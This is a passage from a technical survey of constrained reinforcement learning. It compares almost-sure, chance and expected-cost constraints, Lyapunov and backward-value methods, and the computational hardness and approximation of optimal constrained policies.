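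In the two-round example, a run that exceeds the budget has a total cost of 2, so its penalty is 2λ. If the first round incurs a cost, choosing "fast" again is worth 3 − λ on average, so the agent follows the cautious policy whenever λ is above 2. An ordinary Lagrange multiplier cannot single out this policy because it penalizes every unit of cost, including cost within the budget.

Jiang and colleagues prove that their method approaches the almost-sure constraint as λ grows without limit. They also prove that any λ above a certain level keeps the average cost within budget. They are more interested in limiting the average cost and consider the almost-sure constraint too conservative.

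To illustrate this, they describe an agent with a budget of 4 and three possible routes. Two routes each have a reward of 8 and a cost of 5, and the third has a reward of 3 and a cost of 3. Under the almost-sure constraint, the agent must take the third route and earns 3. Their method, which in this example has to take each route at least 10% of the time, earns an average of 4 and keeps the average cost below 4. But all of the extra reward comes from the 20% of runs that go over budget, so the example doesn't justify relaxing the constraint if overspending is unacceptable.

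Their experiments compare average costs too. On two simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 15, their method had the highest return among those that met the limit. CPO had a similar return on one or both tasks but exceeded the limit. In a grid world where the agent had to avoid pits, another method had a higher return than theirs, but its average cost was more than twice the limit of 2.

The grid-world algorithm, Safe DQN, also reduces λ by 5%, down to a minimum, whenever every recent episode has stayed within the limit. This makes the agent less conservative, but it means the algorithm is not designed to approach certainty of staying within the limit.

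### How often trained policies overspend

*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) directly measures how often trained policies go over budget. It requires the expected excess over the budget, E[(C − B)⁺], to be zero. This is equivalent to the almost-sure constraint, because an excess that is never negative can average zero only if it is zero with probability one.

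Slater's condition cannot hold here with a limit of zero, so Moghimi and Ávila Pires allow a small tolerance in training. The tolerance also lets the Lagrange multiplier fall after it has risen.

They tested several versions on a simulated car with a budget of 25, using five training runs and 1,000 test episodes for each:

| Training method | Return | Average cost | Runs over budget | Average cost of those runs |
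|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the average cost, without the remaining budget in the state | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
| Limit on the excess, trained for many budgets | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Limit on the excess, trained for this budget | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

The strictest version reduced the share of runs that went over budget from 29.2% to 0.7% (about 35 of the 5,000 test runs), but it also reduced the return by 18%.

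Moghimi and Ávila Pires also compared their method with Sauté RL and other baselines on a standard benchmark. Their method had a higher return than all of the others on 16 navigation tasks, and matched or exceeded them on six more. The benchmark requires only that the average cost stay below 25, so these results do not show which method goes over budget on the fewest runs.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires found that training worked much better if the agent did not divide the remaining budget by the discount factor after every step, because the division inflates early costs. Sootla and colleagues had also left this division out of their experiments.

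Sootla and colleagues describe their pendulum policies as safe with probability one. Their proof supports this claim for an exact solution with an infinite penalty, but 100 test runs per policy cannot establish it for a trained network.

A separate check on each action can give a stronger guarantee than the network alone. Wachi and colleagues prove that if costs are never negative, keeping the total within budget is equivalent to keeping each step's cost within the remaining budget. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a check that adjusts each action's limit to the remaining budget and time, and replaces actions that exceed that limit. Such a check can guarantee compliance only if it has a correct upper bound on the cost of every action and never lets the agent enter a dead end.

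### The price of certainty

Wachi and colleagues note that stricter constraints usually reduce the reward. In the two-round example, the agent gives up 1 of the 6 units it could earn without a constraint. The loss can be much larger when accidents are very rare. Suppose "fast" had a one-in-a-million chance of a cost of 2 and otherwise had no cost. The almost-sure constraint would limit the agent to a value of 2, while a chance constraint that allowed one run in a thousand to exceed the budget would let it earn almost exactly 6.

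The loss is sometimes smaller in practice. Moghimi and Ávila Pires point out that several methods with stricter constraints have outperformed standard ones even on benchmarks that measure cost only on average. But their own results for the car show a clear trade-off between return and overspending.

A more serious objection is that there may be no feasible policy. Engineers often model disturbances such as wind with a bell curve, which has no maximum. If a strong enough gust can always push a drone over its limit, every policy has some chance of failure, and the almost-sure constraint gives the designer no basis for choosing a careful policy over a reckless one. Sootla and colleagues' theory allows this kind of noise, but their result on almost-sure safety assumes that some policy avoids the infinite penalty. In their driving tasks, they kept the unsafe region in a fixed place because placing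 it at random might have made some tasks impossible.

One reply is that real disturbances have a maximum, so the designer should use a model that includes it. The guarantee then holds only if no disturbance exceeds the modeled maximum. When nobody can state a credible maximum, a chance constraint with a very small δ seems better because it makes the remaining risk explicit. Almost-sure constraints are easier to justify for costs that the agent controls directly, such as the money it spends or the doses it gives.

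## Can a limit on the whole run be enforced by rules for single steps?

A rule for single steps is easier to enforce than a limit on the average total cost, because software can check each action before the agent takes it. The rule can also apply during training, which matters if a real robot has to learn by trial and error. Policies may exceed the limit during Lagrangian training, and *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) gives this as a reason to look for per-step rules that guarantee the global limit.

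One such rule limits the expected cost of each step to B/H, where B is the budget for the whole run and H is the maximum number of steps. Chow and colleagues point out that this can be much stricter than the original limit. In their main experiment, an agent has at most 200 steps to cross a grid and may hit at most five obstacles on average, so the rule allows an average of 0.025 obstacles per step. A direct route takes 24 to 48 steps, so the rule allows an agent on such a route to hit at most 1.2 obstacles on average.

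### An allowance for every state

The method that Chow and colleagues propose lets the allowance vary from state to state. It uses a Lyapunov function, a tool from control theory that engineers use to show that a system is stable. Here the function gives each state s a number L(s) ≥ 0, which serves as an allowance for the expected cost of the rest of the run. The allowance is at most B at the start and 0 at the end. In every state, the policy π must satisfy

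Σ π(a | s) [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) L(s′)] ≤ L(s),

where the outer sum covers the actions and the inner one the possible next states. In other words, the expected cost of this step plus the expected allowance afterwards must not exceed the current allowance.

This guarantees the global limit. The allowance at each step is at least that step's cost plus the expected allowance at the next step, and this continues until the allowance is 0. The expected total cost is therefore at most the starting allowance L, which is at most B.

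Once the designer has chosen L, the inequality is linear in the action probabilities for that state. Finding the best probabilities is then a small linear program with one variable per action. For the grid, the agent solves 625 programs with four variables each instead of one with 2,500 variables, but it has to solve them repeatedly.

Passing the check at every step still limits only the average cost. Suppose the two-round example has a limit of 1 on the expected total cost, with allowances of 1 in round one and 0.5 in round two. Playing "fast" twice passes both checks, but a quarter of the runs cost 2.

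### Choosing the allowances

*Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning* (2021) notes that designing a Lyapunov function is not trivial. Chow and colleagues start from a baseline policy that meets the limit, such as the one with the lowest expected cost. The baseline's expected remaining cost satisfies all the conditions on L, but it leaves no room for a policy that costs more. To make room, the method distributes any unused budget among the states as extra allowance. It then finds a better policy within the new allowances, makes that policy the baseline and repeats. Chow and colleagues prove that every new policy stays within the limit and performs at least as well as the previous one.

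Suppose the limit in the two-round example is 0.5 and the baseline plays "slow" twice. The baseline incurs no cost, so the whole 0.5 is unused. Dividing it equally adds 0.25 per round, which gives allowances of 0.5 in round one and 0.25 in round two. The agent can then play "fast" with probability one half in each round. This earns 4, the most any policy can earn under this limit.

But if the reward for "fast" in round two is 11 instead of 3, an agent with the same equal extra allowances earns 8, while the best policy plays "slow" and then "fast" and earns 12. Repeating the process doesn't help, because the new baseline uses the whole budget and leaves nothing to redistribute. Allowances of 0.5 in both rounds would have given the best policy directly.

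The best policy's own expected remaining cost is always a Lyapunov function that permits that policy, but calculating it requires already knowing the best policy. Chow and colleagues prove that they can construct a suitable function without this knowledge if the baseline is close enough to the best policy, but it has to be extremely close. With a budget of 5 and runs of up to 200 steps, the two policies' action probabilities could differ by at most about 0.006 percentage points in any state, even if the baseline never hit an obstacle. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is hard to verify and that their practical algorithms are not guaranteed to find the best policy.

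Their main rule for distributing the unused budget makes the sum of the extra allowances as large as possible. It therefore assigns the entire unused budget to the state that the baseline visits least, because an allowance there adds least to the average cost. If the unused budget is 0.5 and the baseline visits that state once per 100 runs on average, the state receives an extra allowance of 50. The limit on the average still holds, but the rule permits very high costs in rare situations and does not depend on where the agent could earn the most reward. The versions for neural networks use a constant extra allowance instead.

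### The 2018 grid experiment

The grid had 25 × 25 squares. The agent received 1,000 for reaching its destination and lost 1 for each move, and 5% of moves went to a random neighbouring square. Chow and colleagues varied the share of squares with obstacles from 0 to 50% and averaged the results over 20 trials.

When the algorithms had an exact model of the grid, the fixed per-step rule and another conservative method stayed within the limit but earned little more return than the starting policy, which only minimised cost. The Lyapunov version of policy iteration, a standard planning algorithm, stayed within the limit and earned a high return at every obstacle density. Lagrangian methods were nearly optimal in most settings but began to exceed the limit as obstacles became more common.

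Chow and colleagues also trained neural networks without a model, using limits of 1 and 5 obstacles. Training started from a random policy, so the agent could exceed the limit at first. Once it found a policy within the limit, all its later policies stayed within the limit. Lagrangian training broke the limit more often, and its results depended heavily on the starting conditions.

This was a small test by current standards, and the guarantee holds only when the calculations are exact. A neural network that underestimates the remaining cost can allow an action that breaks the limit. The algorithms were also difficult to apply to continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) addressed this problem.

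### Estimating the cost so far

Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, replace the allowance with an estimate of what the agent has already spent. Let K(s) be the average cost incurred before reaching state s, and F(s) the expected cost from s onwards. The policy must satisfy

K(s) + F(s) ≤ B in every state s.

A backward value function gives K by estimating what happened before a state, whereas an ordinary value function predicts what will happen after it. The agent can learn the backward function from the same runs and with much the same methods, updating the estimate for each new state from the estimate for the previous one.

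At any given step, the expected total cost of a run is the average of K + F over all the states the agent might be in. If K + F is at most B in every state, the average is too, so the global limit holds. The proof by Satija and colleagues also assumes that the state frequencies have stabilized. They acknowledge that their experiments do not match this assumption.

The inequality is generally stricter than the global limit, because low costs in one state cannot offset high costs in another. How much stricter depends on what the state records. In the two-round example, the limit on the expected total is 1. If the state records only the round, K in round two is the average cost of round one. The agent can then play "fast" twice, because K and F are both 0.5. If the state also records the cost of the first round, K is 1 after a costly round, and the agent must then play "slow". This is the cautious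 policy, which earns 5 instead of 6, and its total cost never exceeds 1.

That may be good for safety, but the designer asked for a limit on the average and got something closer to an almost-sure constraint, only because the state contained more detail. Satija and colleagues leave open how much reward their method can lose.

### Why the updates must be small

K and F describe the current policy, so they change when it does. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and the agent currently plays "slow" in both rounds, so that K and F are 0 in each. Switching either round to "fast" looks acceptable because the other round has no cost under the current policy. If the agent switches both at once, its expected cost is 1, twice the limit. A Lyapunov function avoids this problem because its allowances stay the same during the update.

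Satija and colleagues prove that the new policy stays within the limit if it is close enough to the old one. In each state, the action probabilities can change by at most

(B − C(π)) / (2 c_max H²),

where C(π) is the expected total cost of the current policy and c_max is the highest cost of a single step. In their own grid experiment, B was 20, c_max was 10 and H was 200, so the largest permitted change was 0.0025 percentage points. The agent would need at least 40,000 updates to switch completely from one action to another, and more as it used up the budget. Larger steps are safe if the current policy would meet the limit from every possible starting state. The training procedure that they describe for neural networks doesn't enforce such small steps.

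For continuous actions, the procedure checks each proposed action before the agent takes it and changes it only if the estimate of K + F is above the budget. It then moves the action in the direction that reduces the estimated cost fastest, just far enough to remove the excess. If the policy as a whole has exceeded the limit, training ignores reward and reduces cost until the policy is back within the limit.

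The grid in the 2020 experiment had 12 × 12 squares, about 30% of them pits. Each pit added 10 to the total cost, so the limit of 20 allowed two. Over 20 training runs, the method kept to the limit better than the Lyapunov approach but collected somewhat less reward. It exceeded the limit early in training because it again started from a random policy.

Satija and colleagues also ran three simulated robot tasks with ten training runs each:

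| Task | Steps per run | Limit on the average |
|---|---|---|
| Collect apples and avoid bombs | 15 | 4 bombs |
| Run as fast as possible | 200 | 50 steps above a set speed |
| Run around a circle | 65 | 10 steps outside a safe strip |

Satija and colleagues combined the method with two standard training algorithms. It stayed within the limit for most of training in five of the six combinations of algorithm and task, and did so more consistently than the Lyapunov approach. In the exception, the circle task with one of the algorithms, some training runs found a good policy, while others went over the limit and never recovered. They conclude that an agent cannot be completely safe from the outset without some prior knowledge, and this applies to any method that starts from a random policy.

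### When one constraint can replace another

Both methods exclude some policies that the global limit would allow. Wachi and colleagues ask more generally when a designer can replace one kind of constraint with another, and define two relations. An exact transformation exists when every constraint of the first kind has a counterpart of the second kind that allows the same policies. A conservative approximation allows only policies that the original constraint allows, but may exclude some of them.

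They claim that a limit on the expected total can be converted exactly into limits on the expected cost of each step, with thresholds that vary by step, and that an almost-sure limit on the total can likewise be converted into hard limits on each step. This would be useful because they consider per-step constraints easier to handle in theory and in practice. Most of the algorithms in their survey that guarantee safety during training also rely on per-step constraints.

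The proof sets the threshold for each step to the budget that is left on average. Without discounting, the condition is

E[cₜ] ≤ B − (E[c₁] + … + E[cₜ₋₁]) for every step t,

where cₜ is the cost of step t. For any single policy, this is indeed equivalent to the global limit, provided that no cost is negative. But the right side depends on what the policy did earlier, so each policy has its own thresholds. At the last step, the condition is simply the global limit with the earlier costs moved to the other side.

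The two-round example shows why this matters. With a limit of 0.5 on the expected total, the proof gives these thresholds:

| Policy | Round one: cost | Round one: threshold | Round two: cost | Round two: threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, then slow | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow, then fast | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fast twice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The condition correctly rejects "fast" twice, but only because the threshold for round two has dropped to 0. An exact transformation, by definition, must use one pair of thresholds for all policies. The threshold for round one must be at least 0.5 to allow "fast, then slow", and the threshold for round two must be at least 0.5 to allow "slow, then fast". Any such pair also allows "fast" twice, whose expected total is 1. So no pair of fixed thresholds allows the same policies as the global limit, and the claim fails if the thresholds are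 ordinary numbers. Discounting the costs doesn't change this.

The almost-sure version has the same problem, since fixed hard limits of 1 in both rounds allow runs with a total cost of 2. The remaining budget would be a correct limit for each step, but the designer can't know its value in advance.

The gap can grow with the length of the run. If the global limit allows one "fast" in any of ten rounds, fixed limits on each round that permit all ten choices also permit "fast" in every round, ten times as often as intended. Dividing the budget among the rounds in advance avoids this but excludes some good policies, and a poor division can exclude policies that meet the global limit while allowing others that exceed it. In the two-round example, thresholds of 0.5 and 0.25 exclude "slow, then fast", which meets the limit of 0.5, but allow an expected total of 0.75.

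Other parts of the scheme hold up better:

| Original constraint | Replacement | Relation claimed | Relation with fixed thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected visits to unsafe states | Expected total cost | Exact | Exact |
| Expected total cost | Expected cost of each step | Exact | Not exact in general |
| Probability of ever being unsafe | Expected cost of each step | Conservative | Conservative if the thresholds add up to at most δ |
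| Almost-sure total cost | Hard limit on each step | Exact | Not exact in general |
| The same hard limit on every step | A hard limit that varies by step | Exact | Exact |

The third row relies on Boole's inequality and remains valid because a conservative approximation is allowed to exclude some safe policies. Fixed per-step limits can also be exact in special cases. For example, if the budget is zero and no cost is negative, the total is zero exactly when every step has zero cost. Banning collisions over the whole run is therefore equivalent to banning them at every step.

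### Carrying information between steps

Enforcing a limit on the whole run exactly through rules for single steps generally requires the agent to carry information from one step to the next. For an almost-sure limit, including the cost so far in the state is enough, as in McMahan and Zhu's method.

A limit on the expected total is harder to convert into rules for single steps, because the remaining budget depends on other possible runs as well as the current one. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and the agent has just played "slow" in round one. If it always plays "slow" there, it can always play "fast" in round two. But if it chose "slow" by flipping a fair coin, and the rule for round two ignores the result, it can play "fast" only half of the time. The past action and its cost are the same in both cases, so the agent cannot tell from them alone what it may do next. It also needs to know how much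 of the expected budget its plan assigns to the current situation. It can track this, for example, by choosing an artificial budget for each possible next state.

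## How hard is it to compute the best policy under each constraint?

An agent that tracks past costs or remaining budgets has far more situations to plan for than one that looks only at its current state. Under most global constraints, the number of these situations can grow exponentially with the length of the run, and probably no algorithm can find the best policy efficiently in the worst case. The main exception is a limit on the expected total cost, provided the policy may randomise. Efficient algorithms exist for the other constraints, but their policies either collect slightly less reward than the best policy or slightly exceed the limit.

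### What "hard" means

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. If the time grows with the cube of the size, for example, doubling the size multiplies the time by eight. If the time grows exponentially, adding one step to the run may double the computing time.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also yield one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists (P ≠ NP). NP-hardness describes the worst case, so typical instances may still be easy.

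The size of a problem depends on how many digits it takes to write down. A budget of 1,000,000 has only 20 binary digits, so an algorithm that considers every total up to the budget counts as exponential. Computer scientists call such an algorithm pseudo-polynomial because it is fast when the numbers are small.

An approximation scheme finds a policy whose value is within any chosen error ε of the best value. It is fully polynomial if its running time is polynomial in both the size of the problem and 1/ε. A bicriteria approximation may return a policy that falls slightly short of the best value and slightly exceeds the budget.

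### The easy case and the knapsack problem

For randomised policies under limits on the expected total cost, solving the linear program described earlier takes polynomial time. Each additional limit adds one inequality, so having many limits causes no particular difficulty.

Most other cases contain the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold. McMahan and Zhu turn it into a CMDP with a single state. Each item becomes a time step, with its value as the reward and its weight as the cost, and the bag's capacity becomes the budget. At each step the agent takes the item or leaves it, and nothing is random. A deterministic policy is then a choice of items, so an algorithm that finds the best policy also solves the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard.

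Suppose the budget is 10 and there are three items. One has a value of 7 and a weight of 6, and the other two each have a value of 5 and a weight of 5.

| Constraint | Policy | Best value |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total | Randomised | 11 |
| Expected total | Deterministic | 10 |
| At most 10% of runs over budget | Randomised | 10.7 |
| Almost sure or anytime | Either | 10 |

Under the expected-total limit, a randomising agent can take the item with the highest value per unit of weight, then use the remaining 4 units of budget to take one of the others with probability 0.8. The same rule works for any number of items, so the agent doesn't have to search. An agent that cannot randomise has to compare combinations of items, and n items have 2ⁿ combinations.

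Randomisation never helps under an almost-sure or anytime constraint, so these problems are NP-hard whether or not the designer allows randomised policies. Under the chance constraint, the agent can take all three items in 10% of runs, for a value of 17, and pack the best load within the bag's limit in the rest, for a value of 10. The expected value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 17 = 10.7. Anyone who could compute this expected value could use it to work out the value of the best load, so finding the best value under a chance constraint is also NP-hard.

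Designers may want a deterministic policy even where a randomised one is easier to compute. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) illustrates why with a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. McMahan credits Eugene Feinberg with proving in 2000 that finding the best deterministic policy under an expected-total limit is NP-hard.

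### Finding any policy that meets the limits

Finding a feasible policy is easy when there is a single limit on either the expected total cost or the worst possible total cost. The algorithm ignores the reward and minimises that total, working backwards from the last step. If the resulting policy breaks the limit, no policy can satisfy it.

With just two anytime constraints, even finding a feasible policy is NP-hard. McMahan and Zhu prove this using the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums. For example, suppose two delivery drivers share a list of trips, and neither may drive more than half of the total distance. At each step, the agent assigns the next trip to one of the drivers, and its length counts against that driver's budget. A feasible policy exists only if the trips can be divided into two groups of equal total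 distance. Trips of 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 km can, because 8 + 7 = 6 + 5 + 4, but a long list may have too many possible splits to check one by one.

If the limits applied only to each driver's expected distance, the agent could toss a fair coin for every trip. Under the anytime constraints, accepting a lower reward does not make the problem easier, because an algorithm that guaranteed even 1% of the best reward would still have to find a feasible policy.

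Xu and Mannor proved in *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes* (2011) that a single chance constraint can cause the same difficulty. In their version of the knapsack problem, taking an item of weight w earns its value, but the agent avoids a very large penalty with a probability of only 1/2ʷ. If it takes items with weights of 3 and 4, it avoids the penalty with probability 1/8 × 1/16 = 1/2⁷, so multiplying the probabilities adds the weights. Finding a policy that reaches a target reward with a probability of at least 1/2ᵂ therefore means finding a set of items with enough value and a total weight of at most W.

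These probabilities are far lower than a safety requirement would set. With W = 20, the agent needs to succeed only once in a million runs. But *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014) shows that a simple change to the model can turn any required probability into one half, so the problem is also hard for larger probabilities.

Haase and Kiefer study whether the total cost can stay within given limits with a given probability. The difficulty depends on whether the agent has any choices to make and whether a run can return to an earlier state:

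| | Runs never return to a state | Runs can return |
|---|---|---|
| The plan is fixed | PP-complete | In PSPACE, and at least as hard as PosSLP |
| The agent chooses actions | PSPACE-complete | EXP-complete |

"Complete" means that a problem is among the hardest in its class. PP contains NP and covers problems of deciding whether at least half of the outcomes of a random computation are positive. PSPACE covers problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PosSLP is the problem of deciding whether a given arithmetic circuit has a positive output. EXP covers problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. Its hardest problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, even if P = NP. Runs with a fixed number of steps belong in the left column, because the step number can be part of the state.

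The PP result applies even when the agent has no decisions to make, so it is hard to check whether a fixed plan keeps to its budget with 85% probability. But about 10,000 simulated runs are enough to estimate that probability to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. The exact answer is hard to get only when the true probability is extremely close to 85%.

The hardness also depends on the numbers being large or very precise. Haase and Kiefer give a pseudo-polynomial algorithm that adds the running total to the state, as do Xu and Mannor. If all costs are in whole dollars and the budget is $1,000, the algorithm needs to track only the 1,001 totals from $0 to $1,000, plus one category for anything higher. For a chance constraint, Xu and Mannor then solve a linear program over the larger set of states.

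### Counting and rounding the totals

McMahan and Zhu measure the difficulty of an anytime constraint by its cost diversity, D, the largest number of different running totals that the agent could face at any one step. Their exact method, which adds the running total to the state, takes time proportional to

H S² A n D,

where H is the number of steps, S the number of states, A the number of actions and n the largest number of different costs that an action can have.

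Suppose the two-round example had 20 rounds. If a costly round always costs 1, the total is a whole number from 0 to 20, so D is at most 21. If the cost of a bad outcome doubles every round (1, 2, 4 and so on), every combination of costly rounds has a different total. With a large enough budget, D is 2²⁰, or about a million.

If every cost has at most k binary digits, D is at most H × 2ᵏ⁺¹ for one constraint. With 10-bit costs and 100 steps, this bound is about 200,000. McMahan and Zhu note that real computers store numbers with a fixed number of digits, so their exact method technically always runs in polynomial time. This guarantee helps little in practice, since the bound for 32-bit costs over 100 steps is over 800 billion, and they acknowledge that the method can require a prohibitive amount of computation.

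Rounding reduces the number of totals. McMahan and Zhu choose a unit of ε/H and round each cost down to a multiple of it. This understates the cost of each step by less than one unit, so the error over the run is less than ε. In the 20-round example with doubling costs, suppose the budget is 1,000,000 and the designer accepts an excess of 1%, or 10,000. The unit is then 500, which leaves about 2,000 totals within budget instead of a million.

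Rounding down makes the algorithm optimistic. Any policy that meets the real limit also meets the rounded one, so the policy that the algorithm finds earns at least as much as the best feasible policy. Its true running total can be as high as B + ε, but never higher. For one constraint, the running time is at most proportional to

H⁵ S² A (c_max/ε)²,

where c_max is the largest possible cost of a step, and the power of H drops to 3 if every cost is positive. The designer can also set the excess as a percentage of the budget, which works well as long as no single cost is many times larger than the budget. Some bound on the costs is necessary. If costs can be negative and arbitrarily large, the problem remains NP-hard even with a fixed allowance for excess.

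McMahan and Zhu tested the method on knapsack problems with random values and weights between 0 and 1. The exact method took about a minute with 15 steps. From how the time grows, they estimated that 20 steps would take nearly a day. The approximation took about 2 seconds with 100 steps when the total could exceed the budget by 10%. When the total could reach twice the budget, it took at most 0.0008 seconds.

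The budgets in these timing tests were 15 and 100, which the totals could never exceed because no step cost more than 1. McMahan and Zhu chose such a large budget for the longer runs to maximize the number of different totals. The times therefore show how quickly the algorithm processes the totals, but they do not measure how good its policies are when the budget restricts the choice of policy.

### Demanding value instead of limiting cost

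Rounding costs can push a policy over its budget, while rounding rewards can only slightly reduce the reward it earns. McMahan's 2024 algorithm therefore reverses the usual problem of maximising reward within a cost limit. It finds the lowest cost of achieving a given value, then picks the highest value whose lowest cost is within the budget.

The two-round example under an almost-sure constraint has four cases to compare:

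| Value demanded | Cheapest policy | Highest possible total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Slow twice | 0 |
| 4 | Fast once | 1 |
| 5 | Fast, then fast again only after a free round | 1 |
| 6 | Fast twice | 2 |

With a budget of 1, the highest affordable value is 5, as before.

The algorithm adds the demanded value v to the state. When the agent takes action a in state s, it also sets a demand v(s′) for every possible next state s′, and these demands have to satisfy

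r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ≥ v.

In the example, the agent starts with a demand of 5. "Fast" earns 3, so the demands for round two must average at least 2. Demanding 3 after a free round and 1 after a costly one keeps the total cost at 1 or less. Swapping these demands earns the same average reward, but the total cost could reach 2.

With 10 possible next states and 100 possible demands for each, there are 10²⁰ ways to set the demands. Choosing among them is a kind of knapsack problem, so the algorithm goes through the next states one at a time and records only the rounded sum of the demands so far. Rounding errors build up over both steps and states, so the rounding unit has to be about ε/(HS).

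The resulting policy meets the cost limit exactly and earns at most ε less than the best deterministic policy. The running time is at most proportional to

H⁷ S⁵ A (r_max/ε)³,

where r_max is the largest reward of a step in absolute value. If no reward is negative, a variant keeps the shortfall to a given percentage, and its running time depends only on the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest rewards. The method handles one limit on the expected total, the almost-sure total or the running total. According to McMahan, it settled a question about deterministic policies that had been open for nearly 25 years.

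### A budget for every next state

McMahan's 2025 algorithm can handle several constraints at once. The agent carries an artificial budget b, and with each action it also chooses a new budget b(s′) for every possible next state. For a limit on the expected total, these have to satisfy

c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s′) ≤ b,

where c(s, a) is the expected cost of the action.

Suppose the expected total cost in the two-round example may be at most 0.75. Playing "fast" first has an expected cost of 0.5, which leaves an average budget of 0.25 for round two. If the agent sets the budget at 0.25 whether round one was free or costly, a deterministic policy can't play "fast" in round two, because its expected cost is 0.5. If the agent sets a budget of 0.5 after a free round and 0 after a costly one, it follows the cautious policy and earns 5. Swapping those two budgets gives the reckless policy, which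 also earns 5.

For an almost-sure constraint, the highest of the new budgets replaces their average. For a chance constraint, the state includes the running total, and the artificial budget is the allowed probability, from that point on, that the total will exceed its limit. With several constraints, the agent carries one artificial budget for each. The constraints can be of different kinds, such as a chance constraint on collisions and a limit on expected fuel use.

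The algorithm rounds the artificial budgets up to multiples of about ε/(HS) and, like the value-demand method, goes through the next states one at a time. Its policy earns at least as much as the best feasible one and exceeds each limit by at most ε. With m constraints, the running time is at most proportional to

H⁶ᵐ⁺¹ S⁴ᵐ⁺² A ((c_max − c_min)/ε)³ᵐ,

where c_min is the smallest possible cost of a step. McMahan extends the method to continuous states for limits on expected, almost-sure and running totals, if rewards, costs and transition probabilities change smoothly with the state. That version may also fall short of the best reward by ε.

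### Why chance constraints can be approximated after all

In 2024, McMahan described chance constraints as "provably inapproximable". That result applies when the policy must meet the limit. Finding any such policy is NP-hard, so finding one with a nearly optimal reward is too. The 2025 paper approximates chance constraints in polynomial time by relaxing the limit, so that the total may exceed B + ε with a probability of up to δ + ε.

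The small margin removes the difficulty because the hard cases depend on even smaller differences. In Xu and Mannor's knapsack problem with W = 20, the agent must succeed with probability of about one in a million. If the designer lowers this requirement by 0.001, every policy passes.

McMahan's further claim that chance constraints had lacked any polynomial-time algorithm, even an approximate one, for over a decade seems too strong. Xu and Mannor had already proposed rounding for rewards that are not whole numbers. Rounding costs down as McMahan and Zhu do leaves few enough possible totals to solve Xu and Mannor's linear program in polynomial time, as long as the costs are bounded, which McMahan's theorem also assumes. Because the linear program enforces the probability limit exactly, the resulting policy costs more than B + ε in at most a fraction δ of runs, and it earns at least the best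 feasible value. The 2025 algorithm adds the ability to find deterministic policies and to combine different kinds of constraints.

Rounding and linear programming also work together for a limit on CVaR, the average total cost of the worst fraction α of runs, because fixing the threshold turns the CVaR limit into a limit on an expected cost. The algorithm only has to try the rounded totals as thresholds. If rounding lowers every total by at most ε, it lowers the CVaR by at most ε. The exact problem is NP-hard when α is part of the input, because a very small α makes the limit almost the same as an almost-sure constraint.

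### What a small excess means for safety

Exceeding the budget by ε is harmless if the budget is a round number chosen for convenience, as many spending limits are, but it matters more if the limit is a physical threshold, such as the load at which a cable snaps.

The excess is small but can occur often. Suppose the budget in the two-round example is 0.99 and the designer allows an excess of 0.01. The guarantee then allows the cautious policy, whose total cost is 1, above the original budget, in three quarters of runs.

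For a chance constraint, the designer should compare the error tolerance ε with the permitted failure rate δ. If δ is 0.1% and ε is one percentage point, up to 1.1% of runs may fail, eleven times the intended rate. Reducing ε to 0.01 percentage points lowers the worst case to 0.11%, but it multiplies the bound on the 2025 algorithm's running time by at least a million.

A designer can keep the true total cost within B by giving the algorithm a budget of B − ε. The policy is then only guaranteed to do as well as the best policy for the smaller budget, which can be much worse even when ε is small. In the two-round example, the best value falls from 5 to 2 when the budget falls from 1 to 0.99. In other problems, the smaller budget may leave no feasible policy.

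The loss can also be negligible. McMahan and Zhu compared two versions of their algorithm on random knapsack problems with 10 to 50 steps. One could exceed the budget by up to 10%, and the other was given a smaller budget so that it could not exceed the original one. Their values were close even in the worst of ten trials. Random problems with many small items are a favourable test, because the agent can usually replace an item that no longer fits with a slightly lighter one. If the problem has only one hard limit, using value demands makes this choice unnecessary, because the resulting policy never exceeds the budget and loses only a little reward.

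### Results by constraint

In the table below, "full reward" means at least the reward of the best policy that meets the limits exactly. The approximations assume bounded costs or rewards and a fixed number of constraints.

| Constraint | Policy | Exact problem | Best approximation in polynomial time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total, any number of limits | Randomised | Polynomial | Not needed |
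| Expected total, one limit | Deterministic | NP-hard | Within the limit, reward at most ε short |
| Expected total, two or more limits | Deterministic | NP-hard even to find a feasible policy | Full reward, excess of at most ε |
| Chance, one limit | Randomised | NP-hard even to find a feasible policy | Full reward, excess of at most ε in cost |
| Chance, one limit | Deterministic | NP-hard even to find a feasible policy | Full reward, excess of at most ε in cost and in probability |
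| CVaR, one limit | Randomised | NP-hard | Full reward, excess of at most ε |
| Almost sure or anytime, one limit | Either | NP-hard | Within the limit, reward at most ε short |
| Almost sure or anytime, two or more limits | Either | NP-hard even to find a feasible policy | Full reward, excess of at most ε |

McMahan argues that the 2025 algorithm offers the best possible kind of guarantee unless P = NP. This argument does not cover running time, and the 2024 paper leaves open whether a faster scheme exists.

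### What polynomial time hides

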